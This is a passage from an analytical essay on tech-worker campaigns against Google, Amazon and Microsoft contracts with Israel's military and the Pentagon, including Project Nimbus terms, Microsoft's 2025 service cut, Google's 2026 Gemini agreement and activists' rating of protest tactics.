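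The sister campaign at Microsoft began a month after the sit-ins, so Google's firings did not stop the organising from spreading to other companies. But the campaign probably lost much of its core inside Google and had to recruit heavily just to recover. Just before the sit-ins, campaign members said that about 40 Google employees were closely involved, and Google then fired about 50 people, though these were not necessarily the same people.

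Some protesters may accept those losses because they have another reason to act. Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer, argues that employees of a company involved in wrongdoing are complicit even if they never work on military technology. He suggests that they try to quit or get fired as loudly as possible. On this view, a sit-in can be worthwhile even if Google never changes its position.

### How activists rate the tactics

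Ibraheem's argument appears in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025), which also tries to measure what tech workers do and how they judge their options. Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft employees from the late 1980s to March 2025 and found 153. Anonymous leaks made up 22%, quieter internal protests such as petitions and forum discussions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, which could mean that companies had become harsher or that newspapers had lost interest.

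Abdalla then asked eight current and former tech employees about 37 possible actions, only some of which were used in the newspaper cases. They saw four actions at a time and picked the most and least risky, and did the same for impact. An action's score is the share of times they picked it as highest minus the share of times they picked it as lowest. For example, if they saw an action ten times and picked it as the most risky six times and the least risky once, it would score 0.5 for risk.

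The raters thought riskier actions generally achieved more, with a correlation of 0.58 between risk and impact. Among forms of protest the correlation was 0.88, and disruptive workplace protests and strikes had the highest ratings for both risk and impact. Organising colleagues and working with outside groups scored well for impact overall but scored only moderately when workers needed quick results. Lawsuits and other legal or official routes scored near the bottom for impact. The raters thought quitting in protest achieved much more than quitting quietly, with little extra risk.

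These ratings help explain why activists who felt that time was short chose sit-ins over another petition, but they are much weaker evidence that sit-ins work. Only five people completed the whole exercise, all of them had taken part in worker actions, and Abdalla asked for their perceptions. The rankings were very consistent, but activists can agree and still be wrong about what makes a company change course. The sit-ins were as risky as they had estimated, and Google kept Nimbus.

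### Future employees and another petition

In June 2024 the campaign targeted recruitment. More than 1,100 students and young workers from over 120 universities pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until both companies ended their involvement in Nimbus. The pledge threatened the companies' supply of engineers without asking anyone to risk a current job.

The pledge's effect on hiring is hard to measure, however. Some signers would never have applied or received an offer, and others may change their minds if they get one. The companies therefore lost at most 1,100 recruits to the pledge, and probably far fewer. Even those losses would matter only if the companies struggled to find equally good candidates.

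Amazon workers were still petitioning in November 2026. Alongside its employee petition over Rekognition, Amazon Worker Intifada started one for the public, which had 548 signatures when Saunders wrote about it. Shahrour said that workers had already delivered their demands to Amazon with 500 signers in May 2021, 300 in October 2021 and 1,700 in 2023, and that "three times Amazon did nothing".

It is unclear whether Amazon Worker Intifada is formally part of No Tech for Apartheid. The two share a cause, and Shahrour treats the October 2021 effort as part of the same history. But Saunders presents Amazon Worker Intifada as a group with its own organisers, petitions and public statements, so it is safer to describe it as an ally than as the campaign's Amazon branch.

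Shahrour gave two reasons to expect a better result this time. The workers are now organised, and in 2020 Amazon showed that it could stop selling Rekognition to some customers when it suspended sales to American police. That precedent is encouraging but limited. Amazon Worker Intifada itself points out that the suspension covered only police departments conducting criminal investigations, not federal agencies such as the FBI. The group is also asking the public to boycott Amazon's shop and cancel Prime memberships, which would press a part of the business that the engineers' petition does not reach.

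## Why Google and Amazon have kept Nimbus, and why Microsoft cut some services to Israel's military

Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to cut off services to Israel when they signed the Nimbus contract, whereas Amazon was free to stop selling Rekognition to American police. Microsoft lost the Nimbus tender and supplied Israel's military under separate contracts. It cut off some of those services in September 2025.

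### What the Nimbus contract forbids

Israel made the main restriction public at the start. In 2021 reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at the finance ministry, whether Google and Amazon could shut down their services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he said. The companies also could not deny services to particular government bodies, he told reporters, according to Data Center Dynamics.

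In December 2020 a company lawyer warned Google's executives that a winning bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Israel could change the contract on its own, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages. The contract also replaces Google's and Amazon's usual terms of service with an "adjusted" version, which the finance ministry keeps confidential. Google has continued to tell its staff and the press that its own terms apply.

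Money was the likely reason for accepting all this. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) reports an internal estimate that a data centre in Israel could bring Google $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027. That is far more than Google's share of Nimbus because it includes sales to Israeli banks and companies. According to a later internal report, Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

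In October 2025 +972 Magazine, Local Call and *The Guardian* published an investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The contract bars the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products during its initial term, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The Wire, which republished the +972 article, gives the initial term as seven years. Israeli officials wanted this protection partly because they feared employees or shareholders would push a company into cutting Israel off. The fear was reasonable, since Google workers had done something similar over Maven only three years before the contract.

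The leak also revealed a secret signal for Google to use if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. Google must reportedly pay Israel a small sum based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). The payment could warn Israel of a foreign investigation, and a foreign court is one of the few bodies that might force the companies to stop. Google called any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidentiality orders. Google declined to discuss which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

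### Is cancellation impossible or only expensive?

Google and Amazon could still physically switch the services off, but they would be breaking the contract. Israel could then sue them in its own courts, which have exclusive jurisdiction over the contract. Both companies have data centres in Israel, so a court there could seize property if they refused to pay. It might also order them to keep the services running. Nobody has published the size of the penalties, so the cost of leaving is unknown.

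The penalties make conceding more expensive in the cost comparison that explains Maven. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Google expects another $100 million in profit from Nimbus. Without a penalty, workers would have to threaten it with losses of just over $100 million. A $400 million penalty would raise that to more than $500 million. Google might also lose private Israeli customers if it conceded, and other governments might hesitate to buy from a supplier that had abandoned one of them.

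The ban on singling out particular government bodies may matter even more, because many labour disputes end in a compromise and the ban rules out an obvious one. Under the reported terms, Google would also breach the contract if it kept serving schools and hospitals but stopped serving the army. Google can't wait for the contract to end either, as it did with Maven, because Israel can extend it.

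The companies can still refuse work that Nimbus does not cover. The Google documents mention a second contract for classified work, code-named Natrolite, though Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its involvement. Refusing such a contract would carry no penalty under Nimbus, so workers would need much less power to get a company to refuse.

Executives can use the contract as an excuse by telling employees that it leaves them no choice. The excuse is morally weaker at Google because its managers agreed to the terms after their lawyer had warned them, but leaving would still cost the company just as much.

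### What Microsoft cut and what it kept

No Azure for Apartheid, the sister campaign at Microsoft, is named after the company's cloud service. It had little success in its first year. Microsoft fired software engineer Hossam Nasr after he organised a vigil in October 2024, and later fired two more workers who had interrupted executives' speeches, according to Common Dreams. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza.

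On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, part of Israeli military intelligence, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. People who worked in the unit described its system as collecting "a million calls an hour". Three of them said the army had used the data to plan airstrikes, according to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

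The protests grew the following week, when workers and supporters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle. Protesters also paddled kayaks past executives' waterfront homes. Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025) reported that a group occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, on 26 August and that police arrested seven people. Microsoft fired the two who were current employees for what it called a "break-in at the executive offices", according to CTech, and LeadDev lists two more dismissals two days later. The campaign counted five firings over the headquarters protests.

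A month after the occupation, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. Investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, not the ministry's data. Those records supported parts of *The Guardian*'s account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

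Microsoft kept most of its relationship with Israel's defence ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that it still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation. The unit may not have lost much. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon, whose contract reportedly prevents it from cutting services as Microsoft did.

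Microsoft promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and opened a channel for employees to anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology. The head of Microsoft Israel also left, and the subsidiary now answers to Microsoft France. The Decoder pointed out that the company's final report does not mention the departures.

### Press reports or worker pressure?

In KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), Nasr calls the decision "validation that direct action works". IHRB disagrees, crediting outside journalism and the legal review that followed. The order of events supports IHRB's account. Workers had campaigned for 15 months without getting any services cut. *The Guardian*'s report then led to a new investigation within nine days, before the encampment or the sit-in began.

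Smith also thanked *The Guardian* but not the protesters. This is weaker evidence against the protesters' influence than it seems, because a company that has just fired people for occupying an office has good reason not to suggest that the occupation worked. Microsoft had also named employees' concerns among the reasons for its first review, so workers had helped to raise the subject with management. The sit-in may have made it harder for Microsoft to let the second review lapse quietly.

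Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. The data was on servers in Europe, which exposed the company to European privacy law, and IHRB says this alarmed Microsoft. Pressure from investors probably mattered less. Sixty shareholders had asked for a review of how customers use Microsoft's technology, but AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians* puts their combined holdings at just over $80 million, a tiny part of the company. Shareholders rejected a similar proposal that December, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy*.

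The press investigation was therefore probably the main cause of Microsoft's decision, with worker pressure contributing. But press reports have not been enough at Google and Amazon, which both kept Nimbus after the October 2025 leak, though it was at least as embarrassing for them. The contracts help explain the difference. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so it could present the cut as enforcing its contract, whereas Google and Amazon would have to break theirs. Microsoft could also cut off a single unit and keep the rest of the business.

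### Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon

The contract cannot fully explain why Google kept Nimbus, though, because Google also turned down a request from its workers when it had no contract to break. In April 2026 it was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April more than 600 employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google would be unable to see what the military did with its AI on networks cut off from the outside, so it would have to rely on trust. The Nimbus workers had made much the same argument about Israel.

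News of the agreement came the next day. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", which includes planning missions and choosing targets for weapons. Kent Walker, by then Google's president of global affairs, defended the agreement to staff.

This should have been a good moment for the workers to use their leverage. Google had not yet signed the contract, so it could withdraw without penalty, and the signers included senior people whom it would struggle to replace. In both respects they were better placed than the workers who opposed Nimbus after Google had signed it.

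Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Employees had used its AI Principles to question contracts, as Skaf did over Nimbus. Without the pledges, they could still call the Pentagon agreement wrong, but they could no longer accuse Google of breaking its word on weapons. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* argues that management had spent three years making sure it could accept such work.

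Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. Two months earlier Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had rejected similar wording because it could permit fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court. Google had faced no comparable penalty when it left Maven. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted contracts similar to Google's. It is unclear how much the treatment of Anthropic influenced Google's decision, but any executive considering the letter would have known about it.

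### Liguori and the right to criticise Google after leaving

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, signed the letter. She worked on using AI to save electricity, which she came to call "building the nice face of the devil". After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She posted news articles on internal channels, but she says those containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a rule against "aggressive language". The Pentagon agreement convinced her to leave, and she resigned on 20 October 2026.

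Liguori had signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise Google publicly. She had been prepared to lose her job, but said "being sued by Google is different". She spoke to journalists anyway. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it.

This is a partial gain on the campaign's demand to protect workers who speak out. A former employee who can speak freely may be more useful to the campaign than a current one who stays silent. But the statement was addressed to UK staff and does not protect current employees from dismissal. It was also a small concession, because leaving Liguori alone did not require Google to give up any customers, and suing her would have drawn more attention to her criticism.

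### What changed after 2018

| | Maven, 2018 | Nimbus, since 2021 | Microsoft, 2025 | Pentagon agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $15 million to Google over 18 months, with hopes of much more | $1.2 billion, shared by Google and Amazon | – | – |
| Staff who signed | Nearly 5,000, about 5% | 390 in October 2021, under 1% at either company | – | More than 600, under 1% |
| Exit terms | Google could let the contract expire | Reported ban on withdrawal, with penalties | Standard terms, which forbid mass surveillance | Google had not yet signed |
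| Company response | Staff meetings, then a promise not to renew | Kept the contract; Google fired about 50 protesters | Two reviews, and several firings | Signed and defended the agreement |
| Result | Google left and Maven continued | No cancellation | Some services to one unit ended | Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful purpose |

The dashes mark figures that are missing or too uncertain to compare. The share of staff who signed has still clearly fallen. Google had roughly 100,000 employees in 2018 and has grown since, so 600 signers are well under 1% of its staff, compared with about 5% for Maven. This may be because fewer people now object to military work, or because more objectors are afraid to say so after the firings of 2024, and the signature counts cannot distinguish between the two.

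The most systematic comparison comes from Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, who studied 43 disputes over AI, from exam grading to facial recognition. Using news reports, official statements and legal documents, they identified five things that shaped the results:

- how clearly people could trace a harm to someone responsible
- whether the challengers had allies and publicity
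- what giving in would cost the institution, and whether it had an easy alternative
- whether anyone could enforce a decision
- how the challengers framed the problem

The opponents of Nimbus had allies and publicity, but these did not make up for two weaknesses. The opponents were mostly warning about future harm, and their demand conflicted with a binding contract. Pi and colleagues conclude that the contract made the employees' protests ineffective.

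The researchers' factors fit Microsoft well. *The Guardian* had traced a specific harm to a specific customer, Microsoft could turn off some subscriptions without losing the rest, and European law strengthened the complaint. But the researchers chose well-documented disputes and drew their factors from them, so the study is better at describing what happened than at predicting the next result. The Pentagon agreement also suggests that they put too much weight on the Nimbus contract, since Google rejected its workers' demand in that case without such a contract.

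When harm has not yet fully occurred, Pi and colleagues suggest gathering evidence before demanding that a company withdraw. The photographs that the Israeli army reportedly uploaded to Amazon may help the campaign do this. They give Amazon's workers evidence much closer to the Microsoft revelations than anything the campaign had in 2021, though Amazon's contract remains much harder to leave than Microsoft's.

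Belfield counted the job market in the workers' favour in 2020, but it has probably become less helpful to them since. In January 2023 Google announced about 12,000 job cuts and Amazon about 18,000. Layoffs make quitting riskier and replacements easier to find, at least for ordinary software engineers. AI researchers are probably still harder to replace, but those who object to military work have fewer places to go now that most of Google's main rivals have signed similar agreements.

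Belfield counted the absence of unions as a weakness, but that may be changing. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of a bid to unionise, Fortune reported. They want to stop the Pentagon and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. Only existing union members voted, so the result does not show how many of DeepMind's staff would support a strike.
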